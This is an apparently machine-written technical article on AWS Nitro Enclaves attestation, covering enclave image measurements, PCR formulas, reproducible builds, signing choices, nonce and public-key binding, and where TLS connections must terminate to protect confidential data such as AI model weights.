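# AWS Nitro Enclaves attestation documents and cloud-operated certificate authorities

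## What a Nitro enclave is and what its attestation is for

AWS Nitro Enclaves is a feature of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It lets customers split off part of a rented virtual server as a second, isolated virtual machine, called an enclave, which has no disk, network card or login. Software inside the enclave can obtain an attestation document, a signed record of the code that the enclave booted. Other people or services can check this document before sending secrets to the enclave. The signature traces back to a certificate authority that Amazon runs, so anyone who relies on the document is trusting Amazon, which also owns the machine.

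In a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Alex Graf, a principal engineer at AWS, opened with the case of a company that has put most of its money into training an AI model. A customer wants to use the model on data too sensitive to hand over, so the company agrees to let it run in the customer's AWS account. The data stays with the customer, but the customer's administrators control the machine and could copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which hold the whole value of the company's investment.

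Encrypting the weights isn't enough, because the program that runs the model needs the decryption key. The company can't put the key in the program's image (the file from which the machine boots) because, as Graf pointed out, anyone who can see the image could read the key. The key has to be sent once the program is running, and the sender needs a way to tell the sealed program from a doctored copy that writes the key to a log. Attestation lets the sender tell them apart remotely.

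### Hashes, signatures, certificates, attestation

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nitro Enclaves use SHA-384, whose output is 96 hexadecimal digits long. Changing a single byte of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same string. A hash used to identify software or configuration is called a measurement.

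A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this owner signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate ties a public key to a name. The certificate is also signed, and another certificate contains the public key for checking that signature. This chain continues up to a root certificate, which is self-signed. Because no other certificate confirms the root, the relying party, meaning whoever checks the document and acts on it, has to accept the root in advance.

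Remote attestation combines all of these. A component that the machine's user can't tamper with hashes the software as it loads, stores the results in numbered slots called platform configuration registers (PCRs), and signs a list of the register values. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* defines attestation as using signed register values to prove to a remote party that the boot software is intact.

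For the AI model, the company builds the image, records its measurement, and encrypts the weights. It then sets a rule that the decryption key may go only to a machine whose attestation document contains that measurement. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can enforce this rule, or the company can run its own checker. The customer also has data to protect, since its prompts may contain confidential records that the model's owner shouldn't see. The customer can inspect the same image, because in these designs the code is usually public and only the data is secret.

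A matching measurement identifies the software but is not evidence of its quality. Graf gave the example of an enclave whose builder had put a remote-login server behind the enclave's only communication channel. That enclave would still attest successfully, even though people could log in to it.

### The Nitro System

An enclave depends on the Nitro System, the platform for the virtual servers, called instances, that AWS rents out through its EC2 service. According to AWS (2024), every instance launched since the start of 2018 runs on this platform. AWS designed it to move as much of the work of managing virtual machines as possible from the main processors, where customers' code runs, to separate hardware.

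That hardware is the Nitro Cards, which handle networking and storage and encrypt the traffic for both. They sit in the same box as the main board but have their own processors, which run firmware that AWS writes. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs the cards. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reported that a seventh generation was announced on December 1, 2026. The primary card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the internal AWS network from which commands such as "start this instance" arrive. The second part, the Nitro Security Chip, sits on the main board and blocks unauthorized changes to firmware. The third is the Nitro Hypervisor, the software that divides memory and processors among virtual machines. It has no network stack, no general-purpose file system and no shell.

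AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how a server boots. The Controller starts first, from code fixed in its chip at manufacture, and checks each later stage of its own firmware. If it finds a change, the server is taken out of service. Meanwhile, the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset. After the Controller has also verified the main board's firmware, it has the chip release the processors and then gives them a known-good copy of the hypervisor on a read-only drive. AWS can later replace the running hypervisor with a new version, with almost no disruption to customers' instances.

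All of this checking happens inside AWS. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements for an enclave, which cover the image, the kernel, the application, the certificate that signed the image, and the identity and permissions role of the instance that launched the enclave. None of them covers the hypervisor or the firmware, so a relying party can only infer from a valid signature that the Nitro boot went as it should.

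### How an enclave starts

The customer first packs the application, a Linux kernel and a small start-up file system into an enclave image file. The instance that launches the enclave is called the parent instance, and its administrator sets aside some of its processor cores and memory for the enclave. According to the Linux kernel's *Nitro Enclaves* documentation, core 0 must stay with the parent, and the memory must be in physically contiguous blocks that total at least 64 MiB and come from the same region of the machine as the cores. The rule about core 0 probably explains the minimum parent sizes given in AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, which are four virtual processors on Intel and AMD machines, where one core usually counts as two virtual processors, and two on Graviton, AWS's own line of Arm chips.

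A tool on the parent then sends a start command through a kernel driver to the hypervisor. The hypervisor takes the cores and memory away from the parent, hashes the image and boots it as a separate virtual machine on the same physical server. The first process in the enclave connects back to the parent and sends a single byte, 0xb7, to signal that the boot worked. A developer can start an enclave in debug mode, but then every measurement in its attestation document is zero, which makes the document useless for obtaining keys.

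From then on the only way in or out is the vsock, a local socket between the enclave and its parent. A parent can have up to four enclaves, which can't communicate with each other. When an enclave needs KMS, a proxy program on the parent forwards the traffic. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, the protected session runs between KMS and the enclave, so the parent can't read what it relays. The parent can still stop relaying traffic or shut the enclave down at any time, so an enclave offers secrecy and integrity against its parent but doesn't guarantee service.

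AWS states that an enclave shares no memory or cores with its parent. However, *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that in the worst case the two share the processor's last-level cache, which stores recently used data for many cores. An attacker who times accesses to a shared cache can sometimes infer what a neighbor is computing. Trail of Bits calls the danger debatable. AWS's design paper makes little of it, but recent academic work found such attacks feasible in public clouds. Giving the enclave all the cores that share one such cache would prevent this sharing, but it would require renting a much larger parent.

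### Two parties who might be "the host"

People often describe an enclave as protecting its contents "from the host", but on Nitro "the host" could mean either of two parties in very different positions.

The customer operator rents and administers the parent instance. In the opening case, this is the model company's customer, which has an obvious motive to copy the weights. It chooses when the enclave starts and stops, and it carries all the enclave's traffic. The cloud operator is AWS, which owns the physical server, writes the hypervisor and runs the certificate authority. The two operators' machines also have different vsock addresses, which Trail of Bits lists as 2 for the underlying physical host and 3 for the parent instance.

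The hypervisor removes the enclave's memory from the parent, so even a customer administrator with full rights on the parent cannot access it. No comparable barrier separates AWS from the hypervisor, and AWS is restrained only by how it has built and runs its own system. Trail of Bits recommends a threat model in which developers should assume that an attacker controls the parent's kernel, but must assume that the hypervisor behaves correctly and without malice.

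Almost every question about Nitro attestation has different answers for the customer operator and the cloud operator. For example, whether the host can read the weights depends on the hypervisor's strength for the customer operator, and on Amazon's conduct and engineering for the cloud operator.

AWS makes the same distinction between two "dimensions" of confidential computing, its term for protecting code and data while a processor is working on them. In AWS's *Confidential computing*, David Brown, an AWS vice president, describes the first as protection from the cloud operator. He calls it the more important and says every Nitro-based instance has it by default, with no change to the customer's code. Enclaves belong to the second dimension, which is the customer's ability to divide its own work into more and less trusted parts, or to let parties who don't trust each other work together.

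Brown also writes that an enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as a normal instance. Someone who worries only about AWS therefore gains no extra isolation by moving work into an enclave, and at most gains some evidence about where the work is running. But the model company worries first about its customer, and the enclave adds a great deal of protection against the customer.

Graf argued that one attestation document settles both dimensions. The measurement of the image, in PCR0, shows that the enclave is running the expected software. The signature shows that it's running on Nitro, because only Nitro machines have access to the signing key, and AWS's operators have no way into Nitro machines. The first half of this argument seems more solid than the second, because a relying party can build the image itself and check that the measurement matches. It can't check that operators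 have no way in, and must rely on AWS's description of its own system. AWS currently says there is "no mechanism" by which any of its operators could get in, and supports the claim with a published design, an outside review and a term in its contracts. Verifying the signature doesn't establish how much those are worth.

### From 2017 to 2026

AWS introduced these layers one at a time, so older descriptions of what it can attest are often out of date. The Nitro System dates from 2017. Ali Saidi, an AWS vice president, describes it as the first major cloud platform designed with no operator access to customer data (Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*).

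Nitro Enclaves became generally available on October 28, 2020. AWS (2020) aimed its announcement at customers who had been keeping separate, locked-down groups of servers for sensitive data, which was costly and easy to misconfigure. AWS said that even an enclave's owner could not see what the enclave was processing. At launch the feature ran only on Intel and AMD machines, with Graviton support to follow.

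NitroTPM came next, on May 11, 2022 (AWS, *Announcing the general availability of NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot*, 2022). It is a virtual version of the Trusted Platform Module, a standard security component that stores keys and boot measurements. NitroTPM gave ordinary instances their own measurement registers, but they did not yet have an attestation document that KMS would accept as it accepted an enclave's.

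AWS (2025) did not release EC2 instance attestation until September 23, 2025. It pairs NitroTPM with attestable AMIs, machine images whose full contents can be represented by a few measurements. AWS acknowledged that customers could already lock their own administrators out of an instance but could not verify that a given instance was in that state. The release matters particularly for AI because large models run on GPUs, which attested instances can use and enclaves cannot.

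In June 2026 AWS introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of the hypervisor that all access to virtual machines' memory must pass through. AWS has proved mathematically that the engine keeps virtual machines isolated, though so far the proofs cover only the core operations of starting, running and removing a virtual machine. The engine comes with instances built on the Graviton5 processor, two families of which became available on June 10, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026). An enclave on an Intel or AMD parent instance still depends on a hypervisor without the engine.

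InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that the newest addition, from November 2026, can give each containerized workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and that a confidential mode releases keys only after attestation. The sandboxes can't use a GPU either.

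## Building the enclave image and predicting its measurements

Before the model company can tie its decryption key to an enclave, it must know which register values the right enclave will report. It can compute most of them in advance because they are hashes of a file it builds itself. AWS's command-line tool for enclaves, `nitro-cli`, builds the file and prints the values. According to AWS's *nitro-cli build-enclave*, the build runs on any Linux machine, including one outside Amazon, so a customer or an auditor can repeat it without renting a server.

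### What the image file contains

The build starts from a container image, which packages an application with its libraries and the command that starts it. Developers usually make these images with Docker. `nitro-cli` converts the image into an enclave image file (EIF), which consists of a header followed by several sections. When Trail of Bits studied the format in 2024, the closest thing to a specification was the code of AWS's open-source EIF library.

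| Section | Contents | Registers that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The Linux kernel | PCR0, PCR1 |
| Command line | Text options that the kernel reads at boot | PCR0, PCR1 |
| First ramdisk | The start-up program `init` and a device driver | PCR0, PCR1 |
| Second ramdisk | The application's files, start command and environment variables | PCR0, PCR2 |
| Metadata | Image name, version and build information | None |
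| Signature (optional) | A certificate and a signature over PCR0 | PCR8 (certificate only) |

An enclave has no disk, so its files arrive as ramdisks, archives that the kernel unpacks into memory. The first process, `init`, loads the driver for the Nitro Secure Module, the device that software in the enclave uses to read its registers and request attestation documents. It then switches to the application's files and runs the start command. Because the environment variables are in the second ramdisk, changing any of them changes PCR0 and PCR2.

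The header holds a checksum of the file, and the hypervisor won't boot an image whose checksum is wrong. This catches accidental damage but not tampering, since anyone who edits the file can recompute the checksum.

### Calculating the registers

A register starts as 48 zero bytes, and software can change it only by extending it. Extending means appending new data to the current contents, hashing the whole with SHA-384, and storing that hash as the new contents. In the formulas below, H is SHA-384, Z is the 48 zero bytes, and the vertical bar joins two pieces of data end to end.

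```
PCR0 = H(Z | H(kernel | command line | all ramdisks))
PCR1 = H(Z | H(kernel | command line | first ramdisk))
PCR2 = H(Z | H(remaining ramdisks))
PCR3 = H(Z | name of the parent instance's role)
PCR4 = H(Z | ID of the parent instance)
PCR8 = H(Z | H(signing certificate))
```

Trail of Bits published the formulas for PCR0, PCR1, PCR2 and PCR8, and AWS documents the recipes for PCR3 and PCR4. The registers that depend on the image file take in a hash, whereas PCR3 and PCR4 take in plain text. The code of QEMU, an open-source machine emulator that can imitate an enclave, follows the same pattern. For PCR8, the certificate has to be in binary form (DER), because hashing the usual text file (PEM) gives a different result. AWS's *nitro-cli pcr* describes a command that calculates PCR8 from the PEM file.

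According to Trail of Bits' formula, PCR0 covers the image file's section data and leaves out the section headers. AWS's current table instead describes PCR0 as a measure of the file's contents "without the section data". That phrase is probably a mistake, and anyone who wrote a checker from it would get the wrong value.

AWS builds its "hello world" sample both with and without a signature. Both builds have the same PCR0 (beginning 7fb5c55b), PCR1 and PCR2, and the signed build also has a PCR8. This follows from the formulas, which leave the signature section out of the first three hashes. A developer can therefore sign an image after other people have checked its PCR0.

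PCR3 is the easiest register to calculate by hand. Suppose the parent instance has a role, which is a named set of permissions, called Webserver in account 123456789012. AWS identifies this role by the string `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver`. The input to the hash is 48 zero bytes followed by this 40-character string, or 88 bytes in total. AWS gives its SHA-384 hash, which begins 78fce75d and ends 2e6921e6. A stray line break at the end of the string would produce a different hash.

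The same steps with the instance ID `i-1234567890abcdef0` give a PCR4 that begins 08f996b5. AWS assigns the ID only when the parent instance launches, so nobody can predict PCR4 when building the image. PCR4 also changes whenever the customer replaces the instance.

Both registers describe the parent instance, which the customer operator controls. In the model company's case, the customer can choose the names of its roles, but it can't give an instance a role from someone else's account. The company can therefore use PCR3 to tell which account the enclave is running in, as long as it knows the role's full name. Arnaud Brousseau, a founding engineer at Turnkey, which runs its services in enclaves, writes that PCR3 also identifies the region (*Remote attestations are useless without reproducible builds*). That seems wrong, because the region field in AWS's example is empty.

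Brousseau also says that PCR1 and PCR2 are equal in Turnkey's images, which keep everything in the initial ramdisk. But under the formulas, an image with only one ramdisk would have a PCR1 equal to PCR0 and a PCR2 equal to the hash of empty input. That hash is the same for every such image, so a checker would learn nothing from PCR2.

### A build that other people can repeat

PCR0 identifies the image file rather than the source code that people review. The customer in the opening case might read every line of the program that will process its prompts and still not know whether the image came from that source. If the customer builds the image itself and gets a different PCR0, it can't easily tell whether a harmless timestamp or an added backdoor caused the difference.

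Reproducible builds are the usual remedy. A Cambridge technical report by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues says that a correct reproducible build always turns the same source code into a bit-for-bit identical file. The customer can then rebuild the image and compare PCR0. Without reproducible builds, Brousseau argues, whoever runs the build is a single point of failure, because everyone else has to trust that party about what went in. He concedes in a footnote that attestation is still of some use, since a checker can notice when the image changes.

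Compilers make this hard because their output can depend on the time, the name of the build folder, the user's name, the order of files and the number of processor cores. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security*, written in 2025 with the digital-asset company Fireblocks, works through a real example, a cryptographic library that lets several parties compute jointly without sharing their secrets. The recipe identifies the base system by its hash and fixes the exact version of every package the build installs. The tool Kaniko then builds the container and sets its timestamps to zero. Anyone who follows these steps for an Intel or AMD machine should get a container whose hash begins 1e2a520c.

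The recipe then starts a second container, also pinned by hash, and installs `nitro-cli` 1.4.2 in it to build the enclave image. The resulting PCR0 begins with fac540c3 on Intel and AMD, and with 2fd0457a on Arm. A relying party that accepts both kinds of machine therefore needs two sets of expected values. It also needs to know the `nitro-cli` version, because the tool supplies some of the files in the image.

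The British bank Monzo used a similar method for a system that requires several employees to approve sensitive actions. It consistently got matching registers but came to consider the method fragile. Monzo's *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* explains that a Docker build can download anything from the internet, so a build that matches today may not match next year. A change in Docker's interface also once broke the bank's builds.

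Monzo moved to Nix, a build system that can run each step without network access and allows only downloads whose hashes the developer has listed in advance. Its engineers also stopped building images with `nitro-cli` and called AWS's image library directly. Because Nix keeps a full list of what went into an image, they could confirm that theirs contained neither of the two backdoored versions of XZ, a widely used compression program.

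Even a fully reproducible build can start from malicious source code or run on a compromised machine. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation*, a follow-up to the Fireblocks recipe, covers protecting the build machines. Rebuilding on independent machines already helps, since an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

### Components that AWS compiles in advance

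The Fireblocks recipe compiles the application from source, but uses the prebuilt kernel, `init` and Secure Module driver that come with `nitro-cli`. Two people who install the same version of `nitro-cli` get the same PCR1 because they use the same files from AWS, so the matching values don't show whether those files match the published source.

Trail of Bits tested this for version 1.2.2 of the tool by comparing the components installed on an EC2 instance with the copies in the tool's GitHub repository, and then with copies it built from the source code that AWS says it used.

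| Component | Installed copy against GitHub copy | Copy built from source |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Identical | Different |
| Kernel configuration | Identical | Different |
| Kernel command line | Identical | Not produced |
| `init` | Different | Different from both |
| Secure Module driver | Different | Different from both |
| `linuxkit` | Different | Not produced |

The kernel mismatch worried Trail of Bits least. A different configuration probably explains it, and a reviewer can read the configuration and the command line directly. `linuxkit`, which packs files into ramdisks, is an AWS-modified version of a public tool. It runs on the build machine, not in the enclave, so no register measures it. `init` and the driver do run inside the enclave, and Trail of Bits had three files for each, all with different hashes. It could only advise users to examine the differences with a debugger or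 to trust AWS's copies.

A different compiler version would be enough to change the hash, so none of this is evidence of tampering. AWS later indicated in a GitHub discussion that it had not been building `init` reproducibly. The discussion, *Modern kernels*, began when the user roshanr95 (2024) asked for a kernel newer than the shipped one, which was based on Linux 4.14. An AWS maintainer replied that July that the team had restructured how it built the components and now offered kernels based on Linux 6.6. The next release of the tool, 1.3.2, still lacked the new kernel, the new driver and the reproducibly built `init`.

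This has improved since then, though it's hard to tell by how much. In a copy of its README from April 2026, AWS explains how to build all four components with Nix or Docker, and says that `nitro-cli` includes binaries built from this source. By August, `nitro-cli` had reached version 1.4.5, according to the Amazon Linux security advisory *ALAS2023-2026-2034* (2026). A relying party should repeat Trail of Bits' comparison on the version it uses, because the README describes where the files come from but doesn't show that the hashes match.

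A test by Marlin, a decentralized computing project, is a reason not to skip this. Marlin's *Update on init* reports that its developers built `init` from AWS's source after the move to Nix, using the compiler command from AWS's build file. An image containing this build had the same PCR2 as an image with an existing build of `init`, but its PCR0 and PCR1 were different. The difference therefore had to be in the kernel, command line or first ramdisk, and the developers had changed only `init`. They hadn't found the cause, which may have been in the pipeline that made the existing copy.

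This matters even to someone who already trusts AWS's hypervisor, partly because the files reach the user through a package repository, which an attacker could compromise without touching the Nitro System. Users can also avoid AWS's files altogether. A participant in the discussion that roshanr95 started had booted an enclave with a 6.8 kernel compiled from source. Turnkey goes further and takes its kernel from StageX, a Linux distribution that builds every package, including the compilers, starting from 387 bytes of assembly code (Brousseau).

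### Where the measurements leave room for error

The formulas for PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 join sections without marking the boundaries and leave out the section headers, which record the lengths. Two different files can therefore have the same PCR0. Trail of Bits gives the example of moving bytes from the start of the second ramdisk to the end of the first. It judged the flaw unexploitable at the time, but still recommended checking PCR1 and PCR2 along with PCR0.

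The ramdisk example is probably harmless, because the hypervisor joins all the ramdisks together and the kernel should receive the same bytes. Checking all three registers would also catch it. But by the same formulas, the extra checks don't detect a shift in the boundaries on either side of the command line. Someone could move the first few characters of the command line to the end of the kernel, which would remove a boot option and leave PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 unchanged. It isn't clear that the resulting image would boot or be useful to an attacker, but the register values alone can't rule out such a change.

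This weakness very likely remains. AWS still describes PCR0 as one contiguous measure, and a new formula would change the PCR0 of every existing image and break every rule that depends on the old value.

AWS's *Releases* records that version 1.2.0 of the tool added the metadata section, along with options for setting an image's name and version number. No PCR covers this section, so anyone can relabel an old image as a new one without changing its measurements. A checker should keep its own list of which PCR0 belongs to which release and ignore the label.

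Leaving the metadata unmeasured makes builds easier to compare. Monzo found that `nitro-cli` puts a timestamp in each image, so two builds of the same code produce files with different hashes but matching registers. People who compare builds should therefore compare the registers rather than the files. According to AWS, the registers still exclude metadata as of 2025.

Two different programs read the image format. The `nitro-cli describe-eif` command reads a file and reports the expected register values. The hypervisor has its own parser, which wasn't public when Trail of Bits examined it, so they altered valid images and checked which ones booted. The hypervisor accepted extra data between sections and some damage to the ramdisk archives. It also used the section count and starting positions in the header, which the public parser ignored. An image could therefore have one set of measurements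 according to `describe-eif` and another when it runs.

How dangerous this is depends on where the checker gets its expected values. If it copies them from `describe-eif` and the hypervisor measures something else, the checker refuses a key, which is inconvenient but safe. The risk arises when a reviewer unpacks the file with a public tool, sees harmless code, and then takes the register values from the running enclave, because those values could belong to different code that the reviewer never saw.

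Trail of Bits recommends either building from source or running the image and reading its measurements from the hypervisor with `describe-enclaves`. For an image from a stranger, building from source is better, because a correct measurement of unknown code doesn't help much. AWS still offers the `describe-eif` command, and AWS's *nitro-cli describe-eif* doesn't mention any limit on using it with untrusted files. QEMU contributor Chowdhury has since written another open parser, which Amazon's Alex Graf reviewed. This makes the format easier to study but doesn't show how the hypervisor treats a malformed file.

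Some of the other 2024 complaints are out of date. The copy of `linuxkit` that Trail of Bits criticized was based on version 0.8, and AWS moved to one based on 1.2.0 in `nitro-cli` 1.3.2. AWS now also refers readers to a detailed specification of the image format in its library's repository.

### Debug mode and registers left to software

Debug mode lets a developer read an enclave's console output from the parent, but it sets every register to zero. According to AWS, starting an enclave with the `--attach-console` option also zeroes the registers.

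A checker that requires a particular non-zero PCR0 will reject debug enclaves. But if the expected values are copied from a test enclave in debug mode, they will be all zeros, and the checker will accept any debug enclave, whatever code it contains. A general-purpose checker should always reject an all-zero PCR0.

A register can also be zero because nothing has extended it. QEMU's emulation code extends PCR8 only if the image is signed, and PCR3 only if the user supplies a role. A rule that requires PCR8 to be zero therefore accepts unsigned images from anyone.

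Registers PCR0 to PCR15 are locked when the enclave boots (QEMU). Software inside the enclave can use the later registers. Turnkey's code library includes the Secure Module's calls for reading a register, extending it, and locking it, which makes it read-only.

This is useful for things the enclave loads after it starts. For example, a program might fetch a configuration file over the vsock, extend PCR16 with the file's hash, lock the register, and then request an attestation document. A relying party that knows the file can calculate H(Z | H(file)) and compare it with the PCR16 value in the document. If the program adds several files, the order matters, because each new value depends on the one before.

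These registers are only as reliable as the program that fills them. A malicious program could load one file and record the hash of another. Before trusting these registers, the relying party has to check PCR0 and know from the source code that the program measures what it loads and locks the register before running anything less trusted.

### Pinning one build or one signer

A relying party has to choose which values to pin, that is, which values a document must contain before the party will act on it. If it pins PCR0, it accepts only one build. Any change to the image, even a kernel security fix, produces a new value, and someone has to update the rule before the new version can obtain keys. If it pins PCR8 instead, it accepts every image signed under a particular certificate, so updates need no new rule.

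In the opening case, the two parties should probably choose different PCRs. If the model company holds the signing key, PCR8 protects the weights well, since the company can approve new versions of its own software. But PCR8 would give the customer's prompts hardly any protection, because the company could sign a new version that copies them out. The customer needs to pin PCR0, and to rebuild and review the image each time it changes.

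AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together for flexibility. This suits an organization that releases its own keys to its own enclaves. The role restricts which instances can receive the keys, and the certificate restricts which software can. Parties that distrust each other still need PCR0, because neither PCR3 nor PCR8 depends on the code.

A check on PCR8 also accepts old images. If version 1 of a program has a security hole that version 2 fixes, the customer's administrator can still start version 1, which has the same PCR8. AWS's sample command creates a certificate that is valid for 20 days, and `nitro-cli run-enclave` fails if the certificate has expired. Relying on this to retire old versions would be unwise, because AWS documents the failure only for its own command, and QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves* describes how to start a real enclave without that command. Unless the hypervisor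 also enforces the expiry date, an administrator could start an expired image that way.

Renewing a certificate changes PCR8 even if the key stays the same, because PCR8 is a hash of the whole certificate, including its dates. Relying parties therefore still have to update their rules, though less often than with PCR0.

A company also cannot require two people's approval by adding a second signature to the file. Trail of Bits found that the format allows multiple signatures but the hypervisor validates only the first. For anyone verifying the signature outside the hypervisor, the researchers recommend constructing the signed message from the expected PCR0 and checking the signature against that message, instead of extracting the value from an untrusted file.

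Anyone who can use the signing key can get their own code past a PCR8 rule, so the key needs at least as much protection as the secrets behind the rule. In 2024 AWS told developers to copy the key onto an EC2 instance and didn't tell them to set a passphrase. Trail of Bits advised against following those instructions. Since version 1.4.0 of the Nitro CLI, developers have had two better options. They can sign an image separately from building it, and they can sign with a key held in KMS, as AWS's *nitro-cli sign-eif* describes. Trail of Bits preferred signing on a machine with no network connection, which also works with the current tools.

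## Requesting an attestation document and tying it to a session

Once the model company knows which register values to expect, it needs the enclave's actual values. The attestation document lists them, along with up to three values chosen by the program in the enclave, and the signature covers all of it.

The registers identify the code but don't tie the document to a particular session. The three optional values can do that, and AWS leaves their use to developers. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* says only that the enclave and the service it communicates with must first agree on a protocol.

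### The fields

AWS encodes the document in CBOR, a compact binary format for structured data.

| Field | Contents | Type and size |
|---|---|---|
| `module_id` | Identifier of the Nitro module that issued the document | Non-empty text |
| `timestamp` | Time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (UTC) | Positive 8-byte integer |
| `digest` | Hash function behind the register values | The text "SHA384" |
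| `pcrs` | All registers locked at that moment | 1 to 32 entries, numbered 0 to 31, of 32, 48 or 64 bytes |
| `certificate` | Leaf certificate, whose key signs the document | 1 to 1,024 bytes |
| `cabundle` | Certificates that connect the leaf to Amazon's root | At least one, each 1 to 1,024 bytes |
| `public_key` (optional) | A key to which the relying party can encrypt | Up to 1,024 bytes |
| `user_data` (optional) | Any data the program wants signed | Up to 512 or 1,024 bytes |
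| `nonce` (optional) | The relying party's random value | Up to 512 or 1,024 bytes |

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the last two limits. *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, which describes the format for people writing their own checkers, allows 1,024 bytes in its definition of the structure but only 512 in its list of checks. The definition also allows an empty public key, which the checks reject. The user guide gives only the 1,024-byte limit. A document with 600 bytes of user data might therefore pass one checker and fail another. Developers can avoid the problem by staying within 512 bytes and replacing anything longer with its hash.

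`pcrs` lists only locked registers. If a program records a configuration file in PCR16 but does not lock the register, the document will not include PCR16. A checker should treat a missing register as a failure.

The timestamp comes from the hypervisor, while the enclave keeps its own clock. Trail of Bits recommends that users check the timestamp as well as the nonce, but warns developers not to use the timestamp to infer the time on the enclave's clock. According to AWS, the leaf certificate expires three hours after issue. This limits how long a document can be used only if the verifier rejects expired certificates, and three hours still gives an attacker a long time to act.

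### A challenge and a response

Suppose the model company runs its own key server, and the enclave on its customer's parent instance needs the key to the weights. A safe exchange could go like this:

1. The program in the enclave generates a key pair and keeps the private key in the enclave's memory.
2. It connects to the key server through the parent and asks for the model key.
3. The server picks a random nonce, stores it and sends it back.
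4. The program gives the Secure Module the nonce, its public key and a hash of its request.
5. The hypervisor adds the registers and the time, signs the document and returns it to the program, which sends it to the server.
6. The server verifies the signature and the certificates, compares the registers with its list, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and that nobody has used it before. It also checks that the hash matches the request.
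7. The server encrypts the model key to the public key in the document, and the program decrypts it with the private key.

The customer's administrator can see all messages that pass through the parent but cannot learn the model key from them, because the private key never leaves the enclave.

### What goes wrong without each optional field

Without a nonce, the administrator could save a valid document and resend it after shutting the enclave down, and the server would treat the request as coming from a live enclave. The administrator still couldn't read the reply if the server encrypted it with the public key in the document, so AWS suggests that services might skip the nonce for requests that change nothing on their side. But a replay could do damage if each request approves a payment or uses up one run of a licensed model. AWS recommends giving each nonce a limited lifetime and accepting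 it only once.

A very short nonce is almost as bad as none. A one-byte nonce has only 256 possible values, so an administrator who can send challenges to the enclave could collect a document for each one in advance. Sixteen random bytes would have far too many possible values for this to work. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave itself refuse nonces below a minimum length.

Leaving out the public key is worse, because the server then has no attested key to encrypt to. If the program sent its key outside the document, the parent could replace it with its own. The document would still be genuine and the nonce correct, but the server would encrypt the model key with a key that lets the administrator decrypt it.

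The hypervisor signs whatever public key the program supplies, without checking that the program generated the key pair itself. A badly written program that accepted a key pair from the parent would get an equally valid document. The relying party therefore has to confirm, from the source code of the image measured in PCR0, that the private key stays inside the enclave. Trail of Bits also advises against using RSA for this key if there is an alternative.

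User data ties the document to one request. AWS suggests filling the field with the request's parameters or a signature over them, so that nobody can use the document for another purpose. In a post from August 2026, Trail of Bits explains that KMS ignores both the nonce and the user data and relies on a limit on the document's age. Until a document is too old, a malicious parent can attach it to any supported request, with any parameters. KMS still encrypts its replies to the enclave's key, but the parent could request decryptions under several keys and later give the enclave replies to requests the enclave never made.

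Even with all three fields, the enclave can't verify who encrypted a reply. The parent can read the public key in the document and encrypt anything to it. For example, if the enclave is waiting for a key to encrypt customer records, the parent could send one it already has and then read all the records the enclave stores. Trail of Bits considers such attacks basically unsolvable without a secure channel. The enclave has to open the connection itself using TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and the certificate authority it trusts for this should be part of the measured image.

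AWS describes the same arrangement, but adds that TLS is "not absolutely required". That advice seems too lax whenever the parent might be hostile. A key server could sign its replies instead, but developers would then have to build part of a secure channel themselves.

### Where the connection ends

The risk is different when people connect to the enclave than when the enclave connects to a server. A company might offer a chatbot for confidential questions and say that it runs in an enclave. A user's device opens a TLS connection and sends a nonce. The company could terminate that connection on the parent instance, pass the nonce to a real enclave and return the real document. The signature, PCR0 and nonce would all be correct, but the company could read the confidential questions the user then typed.

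Project Eleven's *tee attestation from the browser* notes that attestation is simple only if the client communicates directly with the enclave. On Nitro, the connection is never fully direct because the parent instance carries all the traffic. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

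The usual remedy is to put a fingerprint of the connection's key in the attestation document. The client then compares the fingerprint with the key the server presented when the connection opened. If the connection ended at the parent instead of the enclave, the key wouldn't match the fingerprint.

nitriding, a tool for running network services in enclaves, provides most of the parts for this. According to AWS, it generates a key pair when it first starts, issues its own TLS certificate, ends TLS connections inside the enclave, and returns an attestation document to anyone who sends a nonce. Since anybody can issue such a certificate to themselves, the client still needs to find its fingerprint in the document.

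nitriding can also get a certificate from Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority, which browsers accept without a warning. That doesn't solve the problem either. A public certificate shows control of a domain name, and the company controls the name, so it could get a second certificate for the parent.

Code in a web page usually can't see the certificate of its own connection, so it is difficult to compare that certificate with the attestation document in a browser. Project Eleven adds another layer of encryption, using a shared key derived inside the enclave with ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to withstand quantum computers. If the client has checked that the enclave's part of the exchange is in the document, a parent instance that terminates the outer TLS connection should see only ciphertext.

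### Attacks on attested TLS

Some protocols, known as attested TLS, build attestation into TLS itself. An early example, RA-TLS, was designed for Intel's SGX enclaves and puts the attestation evidence in the server's TLS certificate. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which describes RA-TLS, argued that ending a connection inside an enclave is not enough unless the connection is also bound to that enclave.

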